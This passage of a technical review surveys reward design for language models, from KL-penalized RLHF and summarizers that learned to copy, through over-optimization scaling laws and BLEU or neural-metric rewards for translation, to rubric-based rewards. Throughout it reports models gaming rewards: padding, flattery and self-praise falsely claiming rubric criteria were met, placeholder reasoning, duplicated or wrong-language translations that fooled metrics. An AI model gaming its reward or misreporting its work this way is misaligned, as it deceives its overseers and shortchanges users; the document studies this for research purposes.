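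To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here x is the input, y is the text, π is the policy in training and ρ is the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is large when a text is much more probable under π than under ρ. Its average over texts generated by π is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of π from ρ, measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm.

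The table works through two made-up summaries of 40 tokens each, with β = 0.05:

| Summary | Reward model's score | Increase in log-probability | Penalty | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd wording | 2.0 | 40 × 0.5 = 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary wording | 1.5 | 40 × 0.1 = 4 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

Under the policy, each token of the odd summary is about 1.65 times as probable as before, and each token of the ordinary summary is about 1.11 times as probable. After the penalty, the ordinary summary has the higher reward.

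In theory, the best policy under this reward gives each text a probability proportional to

ρ(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

Under the KL penalty, a text that the original model could never write keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. But with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05, one extra point of reward multiplies a text's relative probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The penalty therefore offers little protection against a rare text that the reward model greatly overrates, if training continues long enough to find it.

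The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes its reward while staying close to an earlier policy. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) applied it to sequence generators by using a network trained with cross-entropy as the earlier policy. Its first author, Natasha Jaques, and colleagues later used the same penalty to train chatbots on logged conversations. Like the mixed loss of Paulus and colleagues, the penalty keeps a generator close to human-like text, but it doesn't require a reference for each input.

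The penalty kept the model's text fluent but could not correct a wrong goal. In one training run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, however innocent the passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished.

### Summarizers that learned to copy

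Ziegler and colleagues then trained summarizers for CNN/Daily Mail articles and for posts from the discussion site Reddit, using 60,000 human choices. They gathered new choices throughout training and regularly retrained the reward model on them. The final systems did very well with the labellers:

| Result | Reddit | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers preferred the system's summary to the human reference | 96% | 84% |
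| Labellers preferred it to the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Sentences copied whole from the text | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 26 | 29 |

The systems had become what the paper calls "smart copiers". They skipped greetings and other preamble but otherwise copied whole sentences, which is an easy way to be accurate. A version first trained on human summaries copied less but was often inaccurate. On Reddit, it copied 6 percent of its sentences, and 11 of its 30 summaries were accurate. On CNN/Daily Mail, it copied 30 percent, and 20 of 30 were accurate.

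The instructions told labellers to reject summaries with information that was not in the text, and did not mention copying. The researchers suspected that some labellers only checked whether a summary was copied, because this is quick. On Reddit, labellers and researchers chose the same summary out of four in 38 or 46 percent of cases (the paper gives both figures). Two researchers agreed about 60 percent of the time, and guessing would produce 25 percent agreement.

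The labellers did prefer copied text, as the reward model predicted. They chose the first three sentences of the source over the human reference in 97 percent of cases on Reddit and 89 percent on CNN/Daily Mail, so a more accurate reward model would have had the same problem. Their preference was defensible for news, since the experts in the study by Fabbri and colleagues also rated the first three sentences above several systems that wrote their own sentences.

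### Better labelling

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) changed how they collected judgments. They sent labellers large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check the work. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed those who performed worst. Before seeing the post or comparing two summaries, each labeller wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities. In a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time.

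The training had three stages:

1. A pretrained model learned from human summaries of Reddit posts with cross-entropy.
2. A reward model learned from about 65,000 comparisons with the pairwise loss.
3. The summarizer trained on the reward model's scores with a KL penalty, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update.

People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human references 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only with cross-entropy, the figure was 43 percent. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters, it was about 65 percent after an adjustment for its longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of this model's advantage over a cross-entropy model of the same size. It also copied slightly less than that model, with 46 percent of its word pairs coming from the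 post in the same order, compared with 49 percent.

The reference summaries were not a high standard, because Reddit users had written them for their own posts. Labellers gave the top mark for overall quality to 23 percent of them and to 45 percent of the larger model's summaries.

The CNN/Daily Mail references had worse faults. Labellers again preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference, so Stiennon and colleagues examined the 20 of 143 cases where that preference was strongest. Thirteen references left out a key point, often because the headline had already covered it, and ten contained information not in the article. ROUGE gives a summary a higher score for matching such information, which the summarizer could only guess.

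### ROUGE and the learned reward compared

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with learned rewards using best-of-N sampling, which involves no reinforcement learning. The cross-entropy model writes N summaries of a post, and the one with the highest score is kept. A larger N means stronger optimization, and they tested values up to 2,048. Human preference for the summaries chosen with ROUGE peaked at a smaller N and a much lower level than preference for those chosen with the learned rewards.

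This is a fair test of the rewards, because the same model wrote all the candidates. ROUGE even had an advantage, since it could compare each candidate with the human reference. But that model was trained on human summaries, so the test shows less about how the rewards handle the strange texts that reinforcement learning can produce.

ROUGE also became less informative as summaries improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57 percent of comparisons between summaries from the cross-entropy models, but on only about 50 percent, no better than chance, of comparisons between summaries from the model trained on human feedback. On the latter comparisons, the larger reward model agreed with labellers 62 percent of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with one another.

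The reward model could also detect errors that barely affect n-gram metrics. When researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97 percent of the time.

### Reward, pretrained model, penalty and labelling

These systems differed from the ROUGE-trained summarizers of 2017 in more than the reward. But the learned reward also did better in the best-of-N comparison and the experiment with Chen and Bansal's system, where little besides the reward changed.

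Pretraining made the learned reward possible. When Böhm and colleagues replaced BERT with a network that had not been pretrained on whole texts, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.51 to 0.32, hardly better than BLEU. Pretraining presumably also helped the summarizers write fluently. Their success was not due to size alone, because the 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the much larger one trained with cross-entropy. But none of the three studies trained a large pretrained model on ROUGE with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, so it is unknown how much of the damage that Paulus and colleagues saw would have remained in such a model.

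The gibberish from the sentiment experiment is strong evidence that training needs the penalty or some other limit. Training on ROUGE would need one too.

The effect of better labelling is harder to isolate because, between 2019 and 2020, the OpenAI researchers also moved to larger models and started reinforcement learning from a model trained on human summaries. In the earlier study, that starting point had already reduced copying on Reddit to 6 percent. Yet the earlier labellers preferred the copying system to this less extractive one in 80 percent of cases.

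It is also unclear whether comparing summaries was the best use of the labellers' time. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have them spend thousands of hours writing good summaries for cross-entropy training, so they had no system trained that way to compare with their own.

### Over-optimization

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimize a learned reward. They trained several summarizers on an earlier reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, and labellers compared the output with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, human preference fell well below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the summaries the model scored highest tended to be the ones people liked least.

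"Learning to summarize from human feedback" includes samples from a summarizer with a KL divergence of 250 nats, compared with 14 and 18 for the final systems. For a post about a broken fridge, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and finished with "pls halp". Its other summaries used nearly the same phrases, though they still gave a rough idea of each post.

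This differs from the fragments that ROUGE produced, and other tests suggest a cause. The researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts that did not ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger one about a quarter of the time. Most of the training posts were about relationships and many asked for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned to associate requests for help with good summaries. Both reward models were also biased toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, they preferred the edited version less than two thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three quarters of the time.

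A learned reward can therefore be gamed as ROUGE can, but it tolerated more optimization first and failed in a different way.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the people, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The large model's score, called the gold reward, then served as the true quality. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

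best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here β is a fitted constant, not the strength of the penalty. The α term describes the initial gain, and the β term describes how quickly errors in the learned reward reduce it. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-N gain peaks at 1.25, when the KL divergence is 6.25 nats, and falls to zero at 25 nats. The researchers fitted the best-of-N formula to data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

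Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold reward that optimization could reach, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. For a given divergence from the original model, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

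Random errors alone would not produce such a decline. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, the true reward rises on average by half as much as the learned reward. The true reward can fall only if the errors are related to what optimization favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point with a reward that is too high by the same amount for every text. Selecting by this reward does no harm because it still ranks every text correctly.

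Later methods have not removed the problem. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits them when GPT-4 judges the outputs. Correcting for length did not help and may have made overoptimization worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how current models use padding, flattery and invented reasoning to raise a learned reward without improving their answers.

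One remedy is to collect new judgments on the optimized model's output and retrain the reward model, as the OpenAI researchers had done. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this over several rounds. Over-optimization decreased as the reward models improved, but the benefit levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimization always remained. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable approach, although it left less room for optimization.

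Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization can only exploit errors. Doubling the comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats more divergence. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by about 40 percent.

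Aouad and colleagues' experiments covered that range, with preferences supplied by a reward model of 70 billion parameters. The best achievable gain grew far more slowly than M or √M. It was harder to tell whether it grew as √(log M) or log M, which fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward models. They optimized by selecting or reweighting sampled responses, and have yet to test the rule with human preferences or with a model trained by reinforcement learning.

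## BLEU and learned metrics as rewards for large language models

The experiments up to 2020 suggested that models of human judgment make better rewards than formulas that count shared words. But in *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models to follow instructions with BLEU as the only reward, and these models did about as well as those trained with a modern reward model. Meanwhile, translation researchers moved from BLEU to neural metrics that predict human ratings, and some of their systems learned to write in the wrong language.

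### BLEU and people's choices between chatbot answers

Chang and colleagues took about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two chatbots and choose the better answer. The data contain no references, so the researchers had other language models write them. They then counted how often each score picked the answer that the person had chosen:

| Score | Agreement with people |
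|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| Length (the longer answer wins) | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references by different strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

With good references, BLEU came within a few points of the reward models. In the 2016 study of dialogue, by contrast, BLEU had almost no correlation with ratings of technical support replies. One reason for the difference may be that many questions to chatbots have a factual answer or ask for a particular layout, so good answers have that fact or layout in common. For example, one person asked what the world's population was in 2000 and wanted the answer in Ukrainian and English. The preferred answer scored higher on BLEU partly because, like the reference,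 it contained the figure 6.1 and a label for each language.

On a larger set of 18,219 pairs, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning because it can score a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "The total cost of the order is 48 dollars". The same sentence with "84" in place of "48" has a BLEU-4 score of 0.75, while the correct answer "It comes to 48 dollars altogether" scores zero without smoothing. BLEU also depends on how a program splits text into words, which causes problems with equations and with languages that do not put spaces between words.

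### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt. They started with a pool of 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks because BLEU had done well on them, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote about 45 percent of the pool's reference answers, and language models wrote the rest.

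The table gives average scores on four question and instruction benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The Llama model had already been trained on the whole pool with cross-entropy loss, because it could barely handle chat prompts before that.

| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
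| BLEU as reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Cross-entropy on the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Cross-entropy on the references, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Random rewards barely helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, unlike the random rewards that improved a Qwen model's mathematics scores. Most of the gain therefore came from the information in BLEU. But cross-entropy training on the same references matched or beat BLEU when run for the same number of updates. These results support using BLEU to learn from good references with little compute, and give no reason to prefer it to imitating the references directly.

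Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not seen any outputs before, compared 120 pairs of responses from the larger Qwen model. One judged the BLEU-trained version at least as good as the version trained with the reward model in 67.5 percent of cases, and the other did so in 52.5 percent. The second annotator preferred the reward model's version in the remaining 47.5 percent, so either reward could have a modest advantage. The comparison rules out a collapse like the one in summaries trained on ROUGE-L.

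On two of three question sets, the BLEU-trained model also made better-supported factual claims than the model trained with the reward model. On the third, the two models matched. These results come from a program that checks claims against web searches. It does not check whether the claims answer the question.

The larger Qwen model picked up a habit during training that probably did not come from the reward. After training on BLEU, it began 27.1 percent of its responses with "Certainly!", although the word appears in under 1 percent of the references. After training with the reward model, it began 35.2 percent with "Sure!" Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency from pretraining.

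### Explanations for the different outcome

Chang and colleagues attribute their success to stronger pretrained models, better references and better training algorithms. They also selected their prompts. Their experiments test some of these explanations much better than others.

The choice of prompts mattered. Trained on 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model reached 45.3 when its initial BLEU scores on them were low, 40.7 when the prompts were selected at random, and 33.4 when its initial scores were high, which is below the untrained model's 34.3. The model may have more to learn from prompts on which it initially scores low, much as BLEU rewards helped translation systems far more in a new domain than in a familiar one.

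The references mattered too, though the strength of the model that wrote them was a poor guide. Chang and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 1,000 hard prompts with references from different sources:

| Source of the references | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original dataset (people and language models) | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
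| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

References from a small Llama model worked nearly as well as Claude's, while Gemini's brought almost no improvement. A likely cause is the length of Gemini's references, which averaged 670 tokens. The model in training could write at most 512, so it could not avoid BLEU's brevity penalty on many prompts.

The role of pretraining remains a conjecture, because every model in the study was pretrained. It is plausible because a model that already writes fluent prose rarely samples the broken sentences that ROUGE rewarded in 2017, so training has little chance to reinforce them. Another run gives some evidence on whether ROUGE would still harm such a model. With a reward that combined BLEU and ROUGE-L, the Qwen model reached 41.6, less than with BLEU alone but well above its starting point.

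Chang and colleagues also did not compare GRPO with an older algorithm. The 2017 summarizers also had a baseline for each article and still learned to write fragments, so GRPO's group baseline is probably not enough to prevent gaming. The amount of training may also matter. The main runs made one pass through 5,000 prompts, and the study does not show whether the responses would have stayed readable with much longer training.

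### Neural metrics as rewards for translation

COMET, the best-known neural metric for translation, is a network trained on human ratings to score a translation, given the source sentence and a reference. COMETKiwi, a related metric, needs only the source and the translation, an approach called quality estimation. Google's MetricX can work with or without a reference. When used as rewards, these metrics are reward models specialized for translation.

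Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on BLEU, on COMETKiwi, or on the sum of the two. They scored each version on both metrics and on xCOMET, a newer version of COMET that served only for evaluation. These are the results of the 7-billion-parameter model for English-Chinese:

| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
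| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Sum of both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Training on COMETKiwi raised both neural metrics, COMETKiwi and xCOMET, by about nine points and lowered BLEU by eight. Training on BLEU raised BLEU by nine points and left the neural metrics almost unchanged, but for Chinese-English it lowered COMETKiwi from 68.27 to 65.35 and xCOMET from 84.99 to 82.12. Training on the sum of the two rewards gave slightly higher BLEU scores than training on BLEU alone in both directions.

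Feng and colleagues describe the BLEU-trained translations as more literal and the COMETKiwi-trained ones as freer but faithful in meaning. A freer translation can score lower on BLEU without being worse, so the fall in BLEU does not prove that the translations got worse. But the rise in xCOMET is weak evidence that they improved, because xCOMET and COMETKiwi come from the same family. The small COMETKiwi-trained model beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both of these metrics, even though Claude's BLEU score is more than 15 points higher. The study has no human ratings of the translations.

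The reward also required the models to write their reasoning in a marked section before the translation. Llama models and models specialized in translation often filled this section with a placeholder, which satisfied the rule. This did little harm to their translations, since Qwen models translated about equally well whether or not they were trained with the reasoning step.

### Translations in the wrong language

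In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found much worse failures when they trained on MetricX without references. They wanted to improve translation into languages with few human translations, so quality estimation was the natural reward. They started from LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a model that covers over 100 languages.

After a large language model was trained with MetricX as its only reward, 92.43 percent of its translations were in the wrong language, up from 7.67 percent before training. MetricX and xCOMET had not learned to detect when a translation was in the wrong language. For an English sentence about gymnastics that was supposed to be translated into Chinese, a Korean translation scored 97.9 out of 100 on xCOMET. An English paraphrase of the same sentence scored −3.08 on MetricX, whose scale runs from −25 to 0 (best).

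In a preliminary experiment, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned another way to exploit the metric, writing every translation twice. MetricX can take a source, a translation and a reference as one string of text, so it apparently treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference.

Liu and colleagues fixed the reward by giving the lowest possible score to any translation in the wrong language and adding a score for how well the words of the source and the translation correspond, which penalizes omissions and additions. The table gives average results for translation from widely spoken and less common languages. BLEU here counts pieces of words, and xCOMET is corrected to give wrong-language translations the minimum score.

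| Reward | Wrong language | BLEU | xCOMET, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.44% | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The version with only the language check had the highest xCOMET score, five points above the starting model, but its BLEU score was three points lower than the starting model's. Liu and colleagues attribute this to translations that add material. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the average length fell from 83 to 79 tokens, closer to the references' average of 62.

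Human judges preferred the full repair's translations to the starting model's by 42 to 24 percent for Azerbaijani-Portuguese and by 51 to 10 percent for English-Kannada, with the rest ties. They did not rate the version without word matching, which had the lowest BLEU score of the three usable versions, so these results cannot show whether its translations were actually the worst of the three.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) reports the same failure in English-to-Chinese translation. When a Llama model was trained with GRPO on two rewards at once, nearly 69 percent of its outputs were not in Chinese. Modifying the algorithm to balance the rewards cut this to 5.6 percent.

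### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) define metric interference as using the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. They studied two ways of using a metric without reinforcement learning, to select training data and to choose among a system's candidate translations. Choosing translations distorted the evaluation more than selecting training data did.

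In one test, the researchers had a system translate each English sentence into Chinese 20 times and used COMET to choose one translation. The COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38. By an earlier estimate, people would normally prefer the new system more than 90 percent of the time after a gain of this size. COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX also improved, but BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21. For about a third of the sentences, COMET and chrF, a metric that counts shared runs of characters, gave conflicting results on whether the translation had improved.

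Human ratings show that gains on related metrics can mislead. At the 2024 WMT translation contest, a system that chose its translations with COMET ranked first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to people. Pombal and colleagues compared metrics by how well they ranked this system against its competitors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with people. COMET scored 0.828, even though the system had used it to choose translations. MetricX (0.822) and xCOMET (0.820) did no better, and chrF did much worse (0.596).

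Switching to another neural metric therefore did not help, and switching to word or character overlap made the ranking less accurate. The researchers also used translations from systems that had not used COMET to train a program that predicts, from several other metrics, the score COMET would have given. This raised agreement only slightly, from 0.678 to 0.685 among the best systems.

### Human ratings as the final test

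*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of trained metrics, other metrics and human judgments. Google's researchers trained Gemma 3, a general language model, on translations they had partly selected with MetricX. They then applied reinforcement learning with five rewards, including MetricX, chrF and a language model that judged whether the text sounded natural.

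For the largest model, the average MetricX error score fell from 4.04 to 3.09 across 55 language pairs. COMET, which was not among the rewards, rose from 83.1 to 84.4. Professional translators then marked errors in ten language pairs, with these results for four of them:

| Language pair | Human error score before | Human error score after |
|---|---|---|
| English-Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| English-Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 |
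| English-German | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Japanese-English | 11.6 | 13.4 |

The translators found clear improvements in seven language pairs, so metric rewards, together with the earlier training, can produce better translations. But they saw no improvement in English-German, although the MetricX error score had fallen by 27 percent, from 1.63 to 1.19, on a different test set. Google's 2016 system had likewise improved its BLEU score without improving in human ratings. Japanese-English translations got worse because the new model mistranslated more names, even though other kinds of error became rarer.

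A gain on the metric used in training shows that the optimization worked, not that the text improved. Gains on related metrics are only slightly better evidence. A different kind of metric can help detect problems. The sharp fall in BLEU exposed the wrong-language translations, for example, although a smaller fall may only reflect freer wording. Simple checks of language, length and repetition can catch failures that a neural metric misses.

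*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) reserves one metric for choosing translations and evaluates them with five others, plus human ratings for one language pair. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), contest organizers Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that choose translations with metrics. They based the official ranking on human evaluation.

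## Which of these failures recur with rubrics and rules

Many tasks for language models, such as giving medical advice, have no single answer that a program can check. Since 2025, researchers have often trained models for these tasks on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, with a second language model as the judge. For simpler requirements, such as a word limit or a required keyword, a program checks the output. Most of the failures of BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr have counterparts in these rewards, even though neither kind counts words shared with a reference.

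### How the two rewards work

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with a reference answer to work from. During training, the judge decides whether a response meets each criterion:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. These are its criteria, with the weights used in training:

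| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 |
| Recommends the safe first dose | 1.0 |
| Warns about correcting the acidosis too fast | 0.9 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 |
| Interprets one of the blood values | 0.3 |

An answer that meets every criterion except the recommended dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A short answer that gives the right dose and explains why more would be risky meets three criteria and scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49, though the doctor who asked would probably prefer it.

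The judge can also read the whole list and give a single score from 1 to 10, which worked best overall for Gunjal and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
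| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly beat a bare rating here, but GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test, the kind of overlap that Pombal and colleagues called metric interference. On a multiple-choice science test, which gives more independent evidence, the best rubric method scored up to 7 percent higher in relative terms than training on the bare rating.

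Unlike n-gram overlap, a judge's score depends on meaning, so a paraphrase can earn full credit, and the garbled sentence about the minister should earn little. A rule also differs from overlap, because it checks one requirement exactly and ignores everything else in the response.

### Credit for a mention

Captions from models trained on CIDEr gained points from "with a" because those words were likely to match something in the reference captions. Similarly, an answer graded with a rubric can gain points by naming a relevant item without discussing it.

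*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on a weighted sum of medical criteria, then used a different judge to grade it on two measures. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria specific to each question, the kind of score that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether the model states an emergency referral clearly.

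| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

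The researchers could see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording an answer changes it. A model could therefore earn a higher reward by dropping the advice and naming an item.

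Errors by the judge make it even easier to earn credit by mentioning something. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 32.9 percent of them, the criterion asked for two things and the response included only one. In another 21.1 percent, the response only touched on the right topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for points that a generic statement earns in place of the required information. Because GRPO compares responses with one another, a response that leaves out a required action can then get as large an advantage as one that includes it.

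One fix is to group related criteria and give credit only if the response meets all of them. Suppose a group has two equally weighted criteria, a hard one the model meets 10 percent of the time and an easy one it meets 50 percent of the time. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is 0.30, and raising the easy criterion's rate to 90 percent increases it to 0.50. If the response has to meet both criteria, and the two are independent, the same change increases the expected reward only from 0.05 to 0.09. Raising the hard criterion's rate from 10 to 50 percent instead adds 0.20 under either reward.

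Grouping the medical criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A single overall score recovered slightly more, so strict grouping isn't essential. Under both methods, no criterion adds points on its own. Neither method returned the model to its starting level. With grouping, one reason is that the reward is still summed across groups, so extra material can still raise the total.

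### Padding

ROUGE recall never penalizes extra words, and most rubrics are close to recall measures. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2 percent of the weight in their rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

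Judges who did not see the rubric rated the medical answers from 1 to 7. The trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model's on completeness, but 2.91 lower on conciseness, 1.10 lower on relevance, 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 1.02 lower on overall quality. This pattern is consistent with the imbalance in the weights, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on rebalanced rubrics, so they did not establish that the imbalance caused it.

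Limiting the length of answers, the reverse of BLEU's brevity penalty, barely helped in the experiment with Qwen3-4B. After training, answers were about four times as long as before. Halving the limit made them 42 percent shorter, but they still contained the wrong things, and appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1.

Training on a rubric does not always lead to padding. In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a model on prompts with detailed instructions and about seven expert-written criteria each. The model's rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its responses became 33 percent shorter. The researchers picked the best version of the model using the same 81 prompts that produced these scores, which may exaggerate the gain. Padding may be riskier in this kind of task because extra material can break an instruction.

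### Stock phrases and templates

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, built a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics and trained a 30-billion-parameter model on part of it. In early runs the reward sometimes rose sharply without any real improvement. They examined the responses with suspiciously high rewards and wrote a filter that gives a response zero, whatever its other merits, if it contains praise for the user's question at the start or for the response itself. They report that training became more stable and could run longer, but give no figures for how common this praise was or how much it had raised the reward.

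Self-praise can include specific claims to have satisfied the rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly made such claims even when the derivation or explanation the user had requested was missing. After 600 steps, all eight responses received full marks for 41.2 percent of prompts. Some of those marks may have been deserved, but the scores no longer distinguished between the eight responses. To measure how much the claims affected the scores, the researchers regraded the responses that contained them, using a judge that had to quote supporting text and was told not to reward bare claims of success.

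Models can also exploit rubrics by adding disclaimers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that safety statements carry 8.4 percent of the weight in the rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues. A standard line telling the user to see a doctor can satisfy such a criterion even if the response ignores the details of the case.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure most similar to the fragments in ROUGE-trained summaries. Late in training, the model filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content. On science questions, every answer ran to the length limit. A stronger judge's score for these answers fell about 22 points from its peak, although the reward stayed high.

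Rules have the same weakness to a greater degree, because a program can't detect that a response lacks substance. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares three pairs of OLMo 3 models, before and after training on rule rewards. In all three, the later model satisfied more constraints but wrote worse responses. The constraint score alone doesn't show this decline, yet several developers' technical reports give only that score, much as many summarization papers gave only ROUGE. Skill at following rules can also be narrow. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models overfit to a small set of constraints and have difficulty with new ones.

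*IFDECORATOR* (2025) adds a judge to the rules and gives a reward of 1 only if the response passes every check and the judge decides that it does what the user actually wanted. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) reports that models answering medical questions had given the answer without reasoning first or ignored the required layout. A reward that also covered these faults made both rarer in two models with 3 billion parameters, and accuracy stayed good.

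### Missing criteria

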